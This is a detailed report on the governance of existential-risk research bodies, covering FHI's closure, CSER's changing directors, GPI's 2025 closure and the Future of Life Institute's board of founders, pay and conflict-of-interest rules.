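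The reason Oxford gave Bostrom, a lack of capacity, explains the freeze better than the closure. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, and a humanities faculty had to process their contracts and grants. Even the ban on fundraising makes sense if every new grant meant more work. By late 2023, however, there was far less of FHI to manage, and Open Philanthropy had already shown that it would pay for administrative help. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. Ough assumes, without offering direct evidence, that the university meant the lab to replace FHI. Whether or not it did, the faculty evidently had capacity for a new group working on the future of AI.

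The most likely explanation is that FHI suited the faculty poorly and Bostrom neglected his relationships there. FHI brought the faculty a great deal of paperwork, did no teaching for it and produced mostly work that its philosophers did not much value. Bostrom therefore needed friends in the faculty, but he spent little time making any. Many university centres survive trouble with administrators because somebody senior thinks they are worth it. FHI seems to have had no such protector after James Martin died in 2013. The faculty's internal papers from late 2023 could still change this explanation, especially if they recorded worries about the email or effective altruism.

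### What Bostrom and Sandberg did next

Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure and told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". He founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which studies how present actions might affect humanity's long-term future. The company dates from August 2023, so he seems to have been preparing an alternative before the faculty decided to let the contracts lapse. *Media resources and contact information*, an undated page on one of his websites that was online in September 2026, lists him as its founder and Director of Research, while his undated CV lists him as "principal researcher". Either title is close to the role he would have had at FHI under a separate chief executive. He appeared at the World Science Festival in April 2026, and its website lists his current subjects as macrostrategy and AI.

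Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Mimir is part of the Institute for Futures Studies, an academic institute outside any university. In 2024 he hoped Mimir would become something like FHI for northern Europe. The institute's undated *Anders Sandberg* page still carries his profile, and the podcast unNatural Selection's *Neurotech* introduces him as a researcher at Mimir. He does not appear to run Mimir. Ord had moved by 2025 to Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit independent of the university.

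### The four questions for FHI

1. Who appointed the head? Oxford employed Bostrom, but he had conceived the institute and helped win its first grant, and there is no sign that anyone else was ever a candidate.
2. Who could dismiss the head? Only the university could. In 2023 it kept him from his own staff for months without dismissing him. Neither FHI's researchers nor its donors had a vote.
3. Who paid? James Martin paid at first and Open Philanthropy paid most of the later bills. Nearly all the money went through Oxford, and even the largest donor could not persuade the vice-chancellor to give FHI more freedom.
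4. Who could close the place? The university had the formal power. In practice the philosophy faculty could do it by blocking new contracts and letting the old ones expire. Oxford has not said publicly which of its bodies took the final decision.

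## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its changing directors

Four people have headed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) since 2013, whereas Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) throughout its existence. None of the four was among CSER's three founders, who had careers elsewhere and left others to run the centre. CSER has therefore had to find, pay and replace its heads. In 2022 it advertised a director's post with funding for five years. The historian who took it accepted a job at Columbia University fourteen months after arriving, and the next advert offered one year.

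### Founded in 2012 or 2015

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. They announced the centre in November 2012. Its website still quotes their aim of devoting "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" to humanity's long-term survival.

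At that point CSER had no offices and no long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post, describes how Price then asked FHI for help with fundraising. In January the two groups applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", which Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta would lead together. CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, agreed to host CSER. Tallinn gave seed money, some of which paid FHI for part of the acting manager's time.

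That manager was FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to his CRASSH profile, he secured CSER's funding and recruited its researchers, and he also led research programmes at FHI until 2015. CSER therefore shared its head with FHI for its first two years.

The founders hoped to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the European application succeeded. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, which suggests that the application failed, or at least that the money came late. CSER's job adverts give 2015 as the year it was established, while its history page begins in 2012. Both dates are reasonable. 2015 is the better starting point for judging the centre's research, but by the end of 2013 the founders had already settled who would host it, manage it and pay for its first steps.

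### The heads since 2013

| Head | Title | Dates | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | 2013 to about 2019 | Genome evolution |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director | 2019–2021 | International relations and biosecurity |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Acting director | 2021–2023 | Genome evolution |
| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 to early 2025 | International history |
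| S. M. Amadae | Director | Since March 2025 | Political science |

The first handover was gradual. According to the *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* page of the Centre for Science and Policy, another Cambridge centre, he led CSER's major research projects until 2020. By then, Rhodes had been executive director for perhaps a year. Before becoming executive director, she had spent three years as an academic project manager at CSER and, earlier, had studied the international governance of biotechnology at Manchester, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Catherine Rhodes* page.

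When Rhodes stepped down in 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as acting director for about two years. CSER had grown to roughly 30 staff, and during this time it split the director's job in two. In a 2021 advert, *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)*, CSER sought someone to take over daily operations, including managing people and money. It hired Jessica Bland, who had worked on science and technology policy at the Royal Society, the innovation charity Nesta and the Dubai Future Foundation. CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022) lists finance, staffing, communications and fundraising among her duties.

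With a deputy in charge of operations, CSER could look for a prominent academic as director. It advertised the new post as one that "develops and succeeds" that of executive director, and required a doctorate and an internationally recognised research record. CSER separated academic leadership from operations, which FHI had only discussed doing, while it had an acting head and no founder-director had to give up any responsibilities.

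Bland's post came with three years of funding, and she was still in it in January 2025, so CSER must have found more money. She was probably still deputy director in late 2026, but the evidence is inconclusive. In August 2026 the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* page listed her as deputy director, but it also listed as current staff a researcher whom CSER had moved to its alumni by January 2025. In September the School of International Futures' *Jessica Bland* page listed her as both CSER's deputy director and one of the school's own principals, a job CSER had earlier said she left in 2021. She may hold both posts, or one of the pages may be out of date.

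### The five-year director

CSER (2022) first advertised on 1 July 2022 for a director to lead a team of 25 researchers. Applications closed in October, and the centre announced in May 2023 that it had chosen Connelly, who started that July.

The money came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tallinn also co-founded. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) page lists a recommended grant of $1 million to CSER. According to the project summary, the institute's support over the previous year had paid for "a full five-year position" for the next director, and CSER could not have recruited someone of Connelly's calibre without it. Grant summaries tend to present the funder favourably, but CSER's advert had also promised five years of funding. It is unclear whether the director's salary came from the $1 million or from earlier gifts.

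The new director's post was funded for five years, until 2028. CSER wrote in the advert that it expected its "ongoing fundraising would include extending this tenure", and the director was to oversee that fundraising. A director who wanted to stay longer would therefore have to help raise the money for their own salary.

Connelly was a professor of international and global history at Columbia, where he had co-directed a social science research centre for seven years. He had also run a research programme on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change from 2009 to 2013. His books include a critical history of the population control movement and a study of American state secrecy. His official biography lists no post at an existential risk institute. In the announcement by CSER (2023), Rees predicted that Connelly would be "a major stimulus" to the centre's work. The choice of a historian who had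 written critically about an earlier campaign against global catastrophe suggests that CSER was looking beyond specialists in its own small field.

"These are my people!" he told the university's news office in November 2023, describing a centre where everyone worried about something that could end humanity. He planned to write a history of the end of the world, and he thought secrecy made it harder to prepare for catastrophes.

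On 9 September 2024, Columbia made him vice dean for AI initiatives. Columbia's *Arts and Sciences Announces Two New Faculty Leadership Roles in AI* (2024) gives the appointment as three years, which would cover most of the time left in his five years at Cambridge. Cambridge advertised his job as CSER director seven weeks later. CSER's staff list still named him as director in January 2025, so he may have held both posts for a few months. He was still a vice dean in June 2026, according to Columbia's *Columbia AI Cross-School Working Group* page.

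Neither university has publicly explained why he left so soon. A senior post at his home university was an obvious attraction that CSER could not easily match. Five years of funding had given the centre a director for at most twenty months.

### The one-year advert and the missing money

The second advert was much more modest. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered "a one year position in the first instance", full-time or part-time, and invited university staff to apply for a secondment, a temporary move from their existing jobs. Candidates had four weeks to apply. The university planned to hold interviews in early December and for the director to start on 13 January 2025.

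Most of the duties were the same. In both adverts, the director was expected to provide "visionary leadership", raise funds and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". CSER had long wanted this security. *The University of Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a job advert from soon after CSER's first year of research, already described the centre's progress towards becoming permanent. About eight years later, CSER was advertising for a director on a one-year contract whose duties still included securing the centre's future.

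The 2024 advert gave the director a new duty, supporting the centre's education programmes. Whether the post could become permanent seems to have depended on a new master's course in global risk and resilience, whose first students were due in October 2025, within the new director's first year. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* particulars described it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. A course brings in fees every year and gives a university a reason to keep the people who teach it, a reason FHI never gave Oxford.

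The course did not give CSER's staff secure jobs, however. The University of Cambridge hired two assistant professors for four years and advertised for a teaching associate for three. On the advertised pay scales, those three salaries total between £126,000 and £161,000 a year before pensions and other costs. In early 2026 the university advertised for another assistant professor, also funded for three years. That advert describes the course as "popular" but gives no student numbers. If the fees bring in too little, these contracts could lapse as easily as a researcher's.

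What happened to the rest of the director's funding is not public. About three and a half of the five funded years were left when the new post was due to start. The Future of Life Institute may have intended the money for Connelly personally, since its grant page names him. CSER may have spent it on other work with the funder's agreement. Or CSER may have saved it for a later appointment and used the one-year post to avoid a long gap without a director. Saved money would explain how the next director could stay beyond a year, but so would a new donor or fees from the course.

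### S. M. Amadae

Amadae became director in March 2025, two months later than the university had planned. CSER had listed her among its 26 research affiliates that January, and she had written about AI and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, one of its senior researchers. The affiliation may have helped her, because the job was for only a year and an insider needs less time to settle in.

Sonja Amadae is a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Her books include *Prisoners of Reason*, about game theory and its influence on political economy. Her practical experience also suited the advert. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page, she had directed an international master's programme at Helsinki since 2021 and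 had helped lead an EU-funded project worth €2.75 million.

A post like this is easiest to accept for someone who has a permanent job to return to. Connelly went back to Columbia, and Amadae's profile still listed her as tenured at Helsinki a year after she came to Cambridge. A researcher who depends on grants would be taking a much larger risk, and a good candidate without tenure might not apply. CSER could attract a wider range of applicants by offering a longer contract, if it could find the money.

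Amadae's original one-year appointment would have ended in March 2026, but she remained director. In a 5 May story about an open course on nuclear weapons, linked from the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, the university's news office called her the centre's new director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* page still listed her as director in June 2026, the latest dated evidence for her post. She must have received an extension or a new appointment, but the university has not published how long it runs or who pays for it.

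In April and May 2026, the institute's website also gave her the title "Professor of International and Global History", which was gone by June. Amadae is not a historian, and CSER had described Connelly's professorship at Columbia in almost the same words. Most likely, somebody reused Connelly's entry and forgot to delete the second line. The mistake is trivial, but it shows why a staff page is weak evidence unless another page confirms it.

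### From the centre up to the university

A CSER researcher works under four levels of authority: the centre, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the School of Arts and Humanities, and the university's central bodies.

The institute opened on 21 November 2023, four months after Connelly arrived. The university formed it from CSER and two centres that work on AI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER had helped launch the Leverhulme Centre in 2016 with £10 million in ten-year funding. The philosopher Stephen Cave became the institute's first director. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, he says philosophy is needed to bring the other disciplines together. CSER was still one of the institute's three centres in September 2026.

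CSER's director sits on the Executive Management Board of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, so the centre has a say in decisions about shared staff and plans, though perhaps not an equal one. By May 2026 the institute's *People* page listed Cave as both co-director of the institute and academic director of the Leverhulme Centre. One of the people above CSER's director therefore also leads a neighbouring centre that may want the same rooms, administrators and donors. There is no public sign that this has caused trouble, but a CSER director would have reason to watch the budget closely.

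The institute also gives CSER some protection. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate* particulars from 2025 list the institute as one of eleven institutions in the School of Arts and Humanities, alongside the Faculty of Philosophy. CSER answers to this institute, which was created for work across disciplines, whereas FHI answered to a philosophy faculty. The institute's leaders would have little basis for objecting that the centre employs too few philosophers.

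CSER also shares administrators with the institute. In January 2025 its centre co-ordinator was also the institute's deputy manager. This should make it harder for CSER to fall out with the people who process its contracts, as FHI did. But it means CSER could not leave the university without losing some of its office staff.

The School is one of six at Cambridge, with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of more than £45 million. Its personnel office handles applications for the director's job at CSER. The centre is a small part of the School and listed 18 full-time staff in January 2025, including the institute's manager. A general hiring freeze or budget cut at the School could hurt CSER badly even if it wasn't aimed at the centre.

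The University Council and the Regent House are at the top of the university's governance. The Regent House, a large assembly of academics and senior staff, is formally Cambridge's governing body. In remarks published by the University of Cambridge, the historian G. R. Evans describes its powers as "mainly deliberative and legislative", while the statutes make the Council the principal executive body. Neither is likely to spend much time on a centre of this size. The institute and the School probably make the decisions that matter most to CSER, such as whether to renew a contract or approve a new post, but the university has not published an account of how they divide these decisions.

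### The advisory board

Before CSER had hired any researchers, it gained credibility from its first advisers, who were famous scientists and philosophers. By 2013 they included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

None of those four was on the board listed in January 2025, which had 15 members and leaned towards policy and the environment. Its members included Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Mami Mizutori, who led the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction. William Sutherland is a conservation biologist at Cambridge, Susan Owens an expert on environmental policy there, and Thomas Homer-Dixon a Canadian political scientist who studies how societies break down. The board also included Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Piers Millett, who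 used to work on biosecurity at FHI. The newer members could give a director practical advice about governments, whereas Hawking had mainly brought prestige.

Six of the board's 15 members had another role at CSER, so it was less independent than its list of outsiders suggests. Rees and Tallinn were on it, though Price was not. Connelly and Bland, the two people whose work it was supposed to advise on, were also members, as were Baum and one other research affiliate of the centre. Someone on CSER's staff acted as secretary. This is normal for a body that meets to discuss ideas, but it would be a poor arrangement for judging a director's performance, because the director would be in the room.

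In any case, the board cannot make that decision. If all nine outsiders had wanted to keep Connelly or offer his successor five years, they could only have written to the university or looked for a donor. Tallinn's influence comes more from his money than from his seat. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page, besides the seed funding, CSER had received more than $200,000 by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away his fortune. Despite such gifts, CSER's researchers criticised the field and its donors, as Luke Kemp did in a paper with Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar.

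### The four questions for CSER

1. Who appoints the head? The university does, through a hiring panel whose members it has not named in its adverts. The founders and the advisory board have no formal vote, although Rees publicly welcomed Connelly.
2. Who can dismiss the head? Only the university can, and it may not need to. A one-year contract ends by itself, so Amadae needed somebody's active support to stay beyond March 2026.
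3. Who pays? Tallinn paid for the start and the Future of Life Institute for Connelly's post. The source of Amadae's salary is not public. The master's course gives CSER a possible income that does not depend on donors, but nobody has published how much it brings in.
4. Who can close the place? The university has the formal power, and the School or the institute could shrink CSER by letting its fixed-term contracts expire. The master's students make this harder than it was at FHI, because the university would have to find other people to teach them.

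## The Global Priorities Institute, 2018 to 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to the same Oxford philosophy faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Like Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), it had to replace its head twice, and it borrowed one of the replacements from a university abroad.

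### What it studied

GPI's researchers were mostly philosophers and economists, and psychologists joined later. The institute studied how people with limited resources can do the most good. That question is broader than existential risk, but GPI had chosen longtermism as its first focus by the end of 2018, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. Much of its work therefore dealt with how bad human extinction would be and how much to spend on preventing it.

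The institute's researchers disagreed about longtermism. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, and William MacAskill wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. David Thorstad, who joined in 2020, argued in a GPI working paper that strong longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters think, because few available options do enough for the far future to outweigh everything else. He later published a challenge to the claim that reducing existential risk has "astronomical value". The publication list in the institute's *History of GPI* also includes work on AI systems that do not resist being shut down, the psychology of extinction and animal welfare.

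Haggstrom (2024) named GPI among the institutes that FHI had helped inspire. The two also shared an office building, Trajan House, and both received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Three heads

| Head | Title | Dates | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilary Greaves | Director | 2017–2022 | Philosophy |
| Eva Vivalt | Director | Early 2023 to about the end of 2024 | Economics |
| Adam Bales | Acting director | From about the end of 2024 | Philosophy |

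Greaves's dates as director begin before GPI formally opened. After stepping down, Greaves, who founded GPI, stayed on as an adviser and research affiliate, remained a professor at Oxford, and took a post at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. A founder with a professorship can give up a directorship without losing a livelihood, which makes a handover much easier.

Vivalt, an established economist, came to GPI on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt thanked Toronto for the leave and promised to return in the autumn to teach. Vivalt also planned to continue a research programme that included the three largest guaranteed income schemes in the United States.

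Choosing Vivalt, an economist, changed the institute's direction. GPI's economists had worked mainly on theory, and she wanted to do more empirical research, expand the network of economists at other universities, and start work in psychology. A successor from inside GPI might have continued the founder's programme with less disruption, but would have been less likely to bring in a new discipline. GPI built the network, and by 2025 it listed eleven economists at other universities as affiliates, but only two postdoctoral researchers and three junior research fellows in economics on its own staff. Vivalt called the in-house economics and psychology teams "stubs" and argued that most of GPI's influence would have to come through researchers elsewhere.

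The second handover went worse. On 1 December 2024, Vivalt wrote in the comments on a post by the Global Priorities Institute (2024) that she had resigned "for personal reasons" and that Bales would be acting director. Bales had joined as a researcher in October 2021 and become assistant director for philosophy. His research is on ethical and social questions about AI, according to Reuben College's *Adam Bales* page.

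GPI had few other people to turn to. In June 2022, its *Our team* (2022) page listed a director, assistant directors for economics and philosophy, a director for external academic engagement, a head of operations, and MacAskill as chair of the advisory board. GPI later advertised for another assistant director in economics. By June 2025, the page showed no director, assistant director for economics or chair of the advisory board, though it still listed Bales under his old title. GPI seems to have closed without appointing a permanent successor to Vivalt.

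Like Connelly and Amadae at CSER, Vivalt had a permanent job elsewhere. There is no evidence that Vivalt's leave from Toronto caused the resignation, but an institute whose director is on leave from another job needs a plan for when that leave ends.

### Hiring during FHI's freeze

GPI had no more legal independence than FHI. GPI's *Job Description* for the economics post places the institute formally within the Faculty of Philosophy and offers a four-year university contract with a possible extension. Yet GPI kept hiring while the faculty was blocking FHI's appointments. It recruited in the autumn of 2020 and issued contracts to three more philosophers, who started between August 2021 and January 2022. By late 2021 it had 15 full-time researchers. Its *Senior Research Fellow* notice then advertised three posts for September 2022, and GPI advertised another for September 2023.

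One likely reason is that GPI produced what a philosophy faculty values. Its first researchers, recruited in 2018, were to publish "in top academic journals", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *New releases*. Like researchers at FHI, they had no duty to teach, but GPI offered to find teaching for anyone who wanted it. In the year to late 2021, its staff wrote seven working papers, sent seven papers to leading journals and had two accepted. GPI also held three online workshops, which 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere attended. In its plans for 2022, GPI warned that its research could become too "ivory-tower" and lose touch with effective altruists who had money to allocate.

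GPI also had supporters in the faculty. Its advisory board included Jeff McMahan, then Oxford's White's Professor of Moral Philosophy, and John Broome, who had held the same chair. They had no vote on GPI's affairs, but a faculty chair would probably hesitate to freeze an institute that both men publicly supported. Greaves was also a philosopher in the faculty. FHI seems to have had no comparable advocate in its last years.

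A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* suggested that GPI had "navigated Oxford better". In November 2024, eight months before GPI closed, Ough made a similar point in a footnote, citing it as a comparable organisation that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy and calling it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

### The argument about money

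GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, later reported in *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought* that Open Philanthropy usually would not cover an organisation's whole budget and that GPI hoped to raise about £1 million more. The charity disclosed that two of its trustees worked at GPI.

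Open Philanthropy remained a large donor. It made a grant in August 2022, then gave £2.07 million in February 2023 for running costs. It lists two further grants together, totalling £2.4 million. Much of this money went through Effective Ventures, the charity that had also handled money for FHI. MacAskill was a trustee of Effective Ventures until September 2023, so for a time he helped govern a charity that passed money to the institute where he was a researcher and chaired the advisory board.

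On 30 November 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether GPI was running short of money. Open Philanthropy's website listed roughly $3 million in grants to GPI every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, then none for a year. GPI had not run its fellowship for doctoral students in 2024, and the commenter had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

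Vivalt replied the next day that this painted "a misleading picture". GPI had other funders, some grants paid for work many years ahead, and the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI applied for or received money. The fellowship had taken up a lot of researchers' time, and most of its value came from a few outstanding participants, so GPI had decided to run it less often and select more strictly. The commenter corrected the original post and apologised.

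Vivalt was right that gaps in one donor's list of grants are poor evidence of a shortage. But Vivalt also conceded in the reply that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously", and did not say whether postdoctoral hiring had stopped. As a departing director, Vivalt knew the accounts far better than the commenter did, though any director would want to discourage rumours that might frighten staff and donors.

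Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) gives independent figures for part of GPI's money. The charity received £932,564 for GPI in the year to June 2024 and spent £222,589 of it. With a small balance from the year before, that left £760,174. GPI therefore had money in hand thirteen months before it closed, as Vivalt's account would suggest. However, the sum was probably less than a year's pay for the 16 staff on its last team page, and the accounts exclude any money Oxford held.

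According to the same accounts, the trustees of Effective Ventures decided in November 2023 to turn its projects into separate organisations, after which they expected to wind the charity up. This meant GPI would lose its main route for receiving money outside the university. It could have survived the loss, because Open Philanthropy had already sent some of its money directly through Oxford.

### A closure without a published reason

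GPI's closing statement gives the date and lists the institute's achievements, but does not explain why it closed. It says that "a community of interested researchers" will continue many parts of its work. Effective Ventures (2025) records only that FHI and GPI have "ceased operations" in its accounts for the following year. Oxford has not publicly explained the decision or said who made it.

GPI does not appear to have planned its closure for long. In November 2024 it published three new research agendas, which had taken nearly two years to prepare. Vivalt described them as mainly for outside researchers, so they could still be useful without the institute, but GPI seems unlikely to have spent that long on them if it had expected to close.

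The lack of a permanent director may have contributed to GPI's closure, since donors may hesitate to renew a large grant without knowing who will spend it. Staff contracts may also have been running out. If the three philosophers who arrived in 2021 and early 2022 had four-year terms, like those GPI advertised in other years, their terms would have ended between August 2025 and January 2026. Closing in July would then have been a natural alternative to finding money for another round of posts.

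The faculty may also have wanted fewer centres. GPI's advert for an economist listed four: FHI, GPI, the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. FHI and GPI have closed, and the Uehiro centre now belongs to the Humanities Division, one level above the faculty, according to the University of Oxford's *Director, Uehiro Oxford Institute* advert. The loss of three centres fits this explanation, but the Uehiro centre survived its move, and there is no public sign of a quarrel between GPI and the faculty. A shortage of leaders and of secure long-term money is a more likely explanation, although there is little evidence for it.

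The staff's later positions are only partly known. Greaves already had posts in Oxford and Stockholm, and Vivalt had a job in Toronto to return to. Reuben College's page still describes Bales as GPI's assistant director, but it is undated and so doesn't show what he does now. MacAskill appeared as a senior research fellow on an early 2025 version of GPI's *Our team* page but not on the June version.

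Researchers who left earlier mostly found conventional academic jobs. Thorstad and the political philosopher Jacob Barrett went to Vanderbilt University, and Christian Tarsney, a former assistant director, went to the University of Texas at Austin. GPI's closing page also lists 14 places its junior economists won at universities including MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. Papers in ordinary journals had given them records that other departments could recognise.

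### The four questions for GPI

1. Who appointed the head? GPI was part of Oxford, so the university had the formal power. It has not explained how it chose Vivalt, or whether it looked for a successor.
2. Who could dismiss the head? Only the university could, and there is no sign that it tried. Vivalt resigned.
3. Who paid? Open Philanthropy was the largest donor on public record, alongside private philanthropists and others. The money came through both Oxford and Effective Ventures.
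4. Who could close the place? Formally the university could. Donors could have achieved much the same by not renewing their grants, and it is not public whether they did.

### Was Bostrom to blame after all?

While GPI was open, it was the best evidence that FHI's director had caused much of FHI's trouble. The two institutes shared a faculty, an office building and their largest donor, and their subjects overlapped. If the faculty had simply disliked longtermists, it probably would not have let GPI hire them throughout FHI's freeze. GPI's appointments in 2021 are still evidence of this, even though it closed in 2025.

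However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of Bostrom's management. GPI was much smaller than FHI at its peak, hired mostly people from recognised disciplines, and its researchers wrote for journals the faculty respected. Even with Greaves as director, FHI would have employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers and sent the faculty a heavy load of paperwork. A small group of philosophers writing for journals might have caused little friction under Bostrom too.

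GPI's closure does show that good relations with the faculty were not enough to keep such an institute alive. Its bearing on the case against Bostrom depends on the unstated reason for the closure. If the faculty refused to renew GPI's contracts too, FHI's former staff would have a stronger argument that the host was the problem. If GPI ran out of money or could not find a director, its closure would reveal little about the freeze at FHI, and Bostrom's neglect of the faculty would remain a large part of the explanation for that freeze.

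## The Future of Life Institute and its board of founders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent American nonprofit that has never had a host university. It was founded in 2014 under Pennsylvania law and is based in Campbell, California. It campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI and gives grants to other organisations. Its five founders make up its governing board. One is also its chief executive, and two are married to each other. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million, and it has hardly needed outside donors since.

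### The five directors

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, chairs the board. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, runs the institute as president and chief executive. Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, is the board's secretary. The other two directors are Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind. All five appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page in July 2026.

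The hours and pay below come from FLI's tax return for 2024, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces.

| Director | Post in July 2026 | Weekly hours for FLI, 2024 | Pay and benefits, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Chair | 16 | $457,840, from a related organisation |
| Anthony Aguirre | President and chief executive | 38 | $513,622 |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Secretary | 5 | None |
| Jaan Tallinn | Member | 1 | None |
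| Victoria Krakovna | Member | 1 | None |

Older pages call Tegmark the president, as did FLI's tax returns up to 2024, when Aguirre was executive director. The titles have since changed, though Aguirre's biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* page still gives his old title. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page collects the returns from 2014 to 2024, which list no directors other than the five founders. The founders have taken turns in the lesser offices, and three have served as secretary.

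FLI has no members who could vote a director out. On its 2024 return, it answered "no" to questions about whether anyone else could elect directors and whether anyone outside the board had to approve its decisions. The remaining directors would presumably fill any vacancy. The bylaws should specify this, along with how long directors serve and how many votes it takes to remove one. FLI told the tax authority that it provides its governing documents on request, but the return does not include them.

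### Counting the votes

If a simple majority is enough, a decision takes three votes. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark have two. They may well disagree at times, but if they vote together, they need only one more director to dismiss Aguirre, the chief executive. Removing Tegmark as chair against their wishes would take all three of the other directors. If the couple support Aguirre, he cannot be dismissed, because his own vote would complete a majority, and if he were recused, the other four could at worst split evenly.

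FLI reported in 2024 that two of its five directors were independent. Under the tax authority's test, which is mainly financial, a director is broadly not independent if they draw a salary from the charity or a related body, take more than a small consulting fee, or have a relative with certain financial dealings there. The two who passed were almost certainly Tallinn and Krakovna. Both are founders, and Tallinn has given FLI money, but the test does not disqualify directors for founding a charity or donating to it.

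They are also the two directors who each gave FLI about an hour a week. That is normal for a charity director and may be plenty when things are going well, but it is not much time to supervise a full-time chief executive whom they have worked with since 2014. If FLI added two outsiders, four of its seven directors would be independent by the tax authority's test. FLI would have to add six for outsiders to outnumber the founders.

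### Pay and conflicts of interest

FLI paid none of its directors from 2014 to 2020. In 2022, the first full year after the cryptocurrency gift, it paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark a combined $949,392, so most of the directors overseeing the money were also paid from it. By 2024, Aguirre was the only director FLI paid directly. Siviq ranks the institute's top salary above those at 91% of similar nonprofits.

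The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires a director who may have a conflict to tell the board, give any relevant facts and then leave while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If it is, the director must leave again for the vote on the transaction. The others must consider whether the deal is fair and whether FLI could reasonably have found a better one. The policy also covers deals with a director's close relatives and with organisations that employ them.

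Nobody who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI may help set a director's pay. In 2024 a subcommittee of independent directors set this pay, based on salaries at comparable nonprofits and the person's previous earnings. FLI had only two independent directors, so the subcommittee had at most two members. The board "may, but need not" bring in outside advisers.

The rules that keep an interested director out of a vote are ordinary and sound on paper, but they suit a board of five founders less well because a single conflict can remove much of the board. On a matter concerning Tegmark's family, both Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark would probably have to withdraw from the decision. That would leave it to three old colleagues, and the rules cannot ensure that they would be willing to refuse a friend.

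The policy is also lenient about posts in other nonprofits. A seat at an organisation FLI works with "shall not by itself create a conflict". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, Aguirre sat on the boards of seven other nonprofits, most of which were affiliated with FLI or grew out of it. One of the seven, the conservation charity Wise Ancestors, received $169,000 from FLI in 2024, a year in which FLI reported no conflicts of interest. Aguirre may have joined its board after the grant, and a seat on a charity's board does not necessarily bring private gain.

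FLI's disclosures are useful but incomplete. The 2025 accounts record $470,826 in payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees to board members without naming them. The names matter because a director who received consulting fees of that size would no longer count as independent. ProPublica marks the 2022 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions but does not describe them. In 2024 FLI disclosed that its "board president and treasurer" were related, probably in wording copied from an earlier year, since Chita-Tegmark was by then secretary and the return listed no treasurer.

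### Buterin's gift

Before 2021, FLI depended on the money it raised each year. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme. Its highest annual income in that period was $3.3 million, in 2016, and by 2020 its income had fallen to $482,479. Open Philanthropy gave it $176,000 that year, equal to more than a third of the total, so losing that one funder would have strained its finances.

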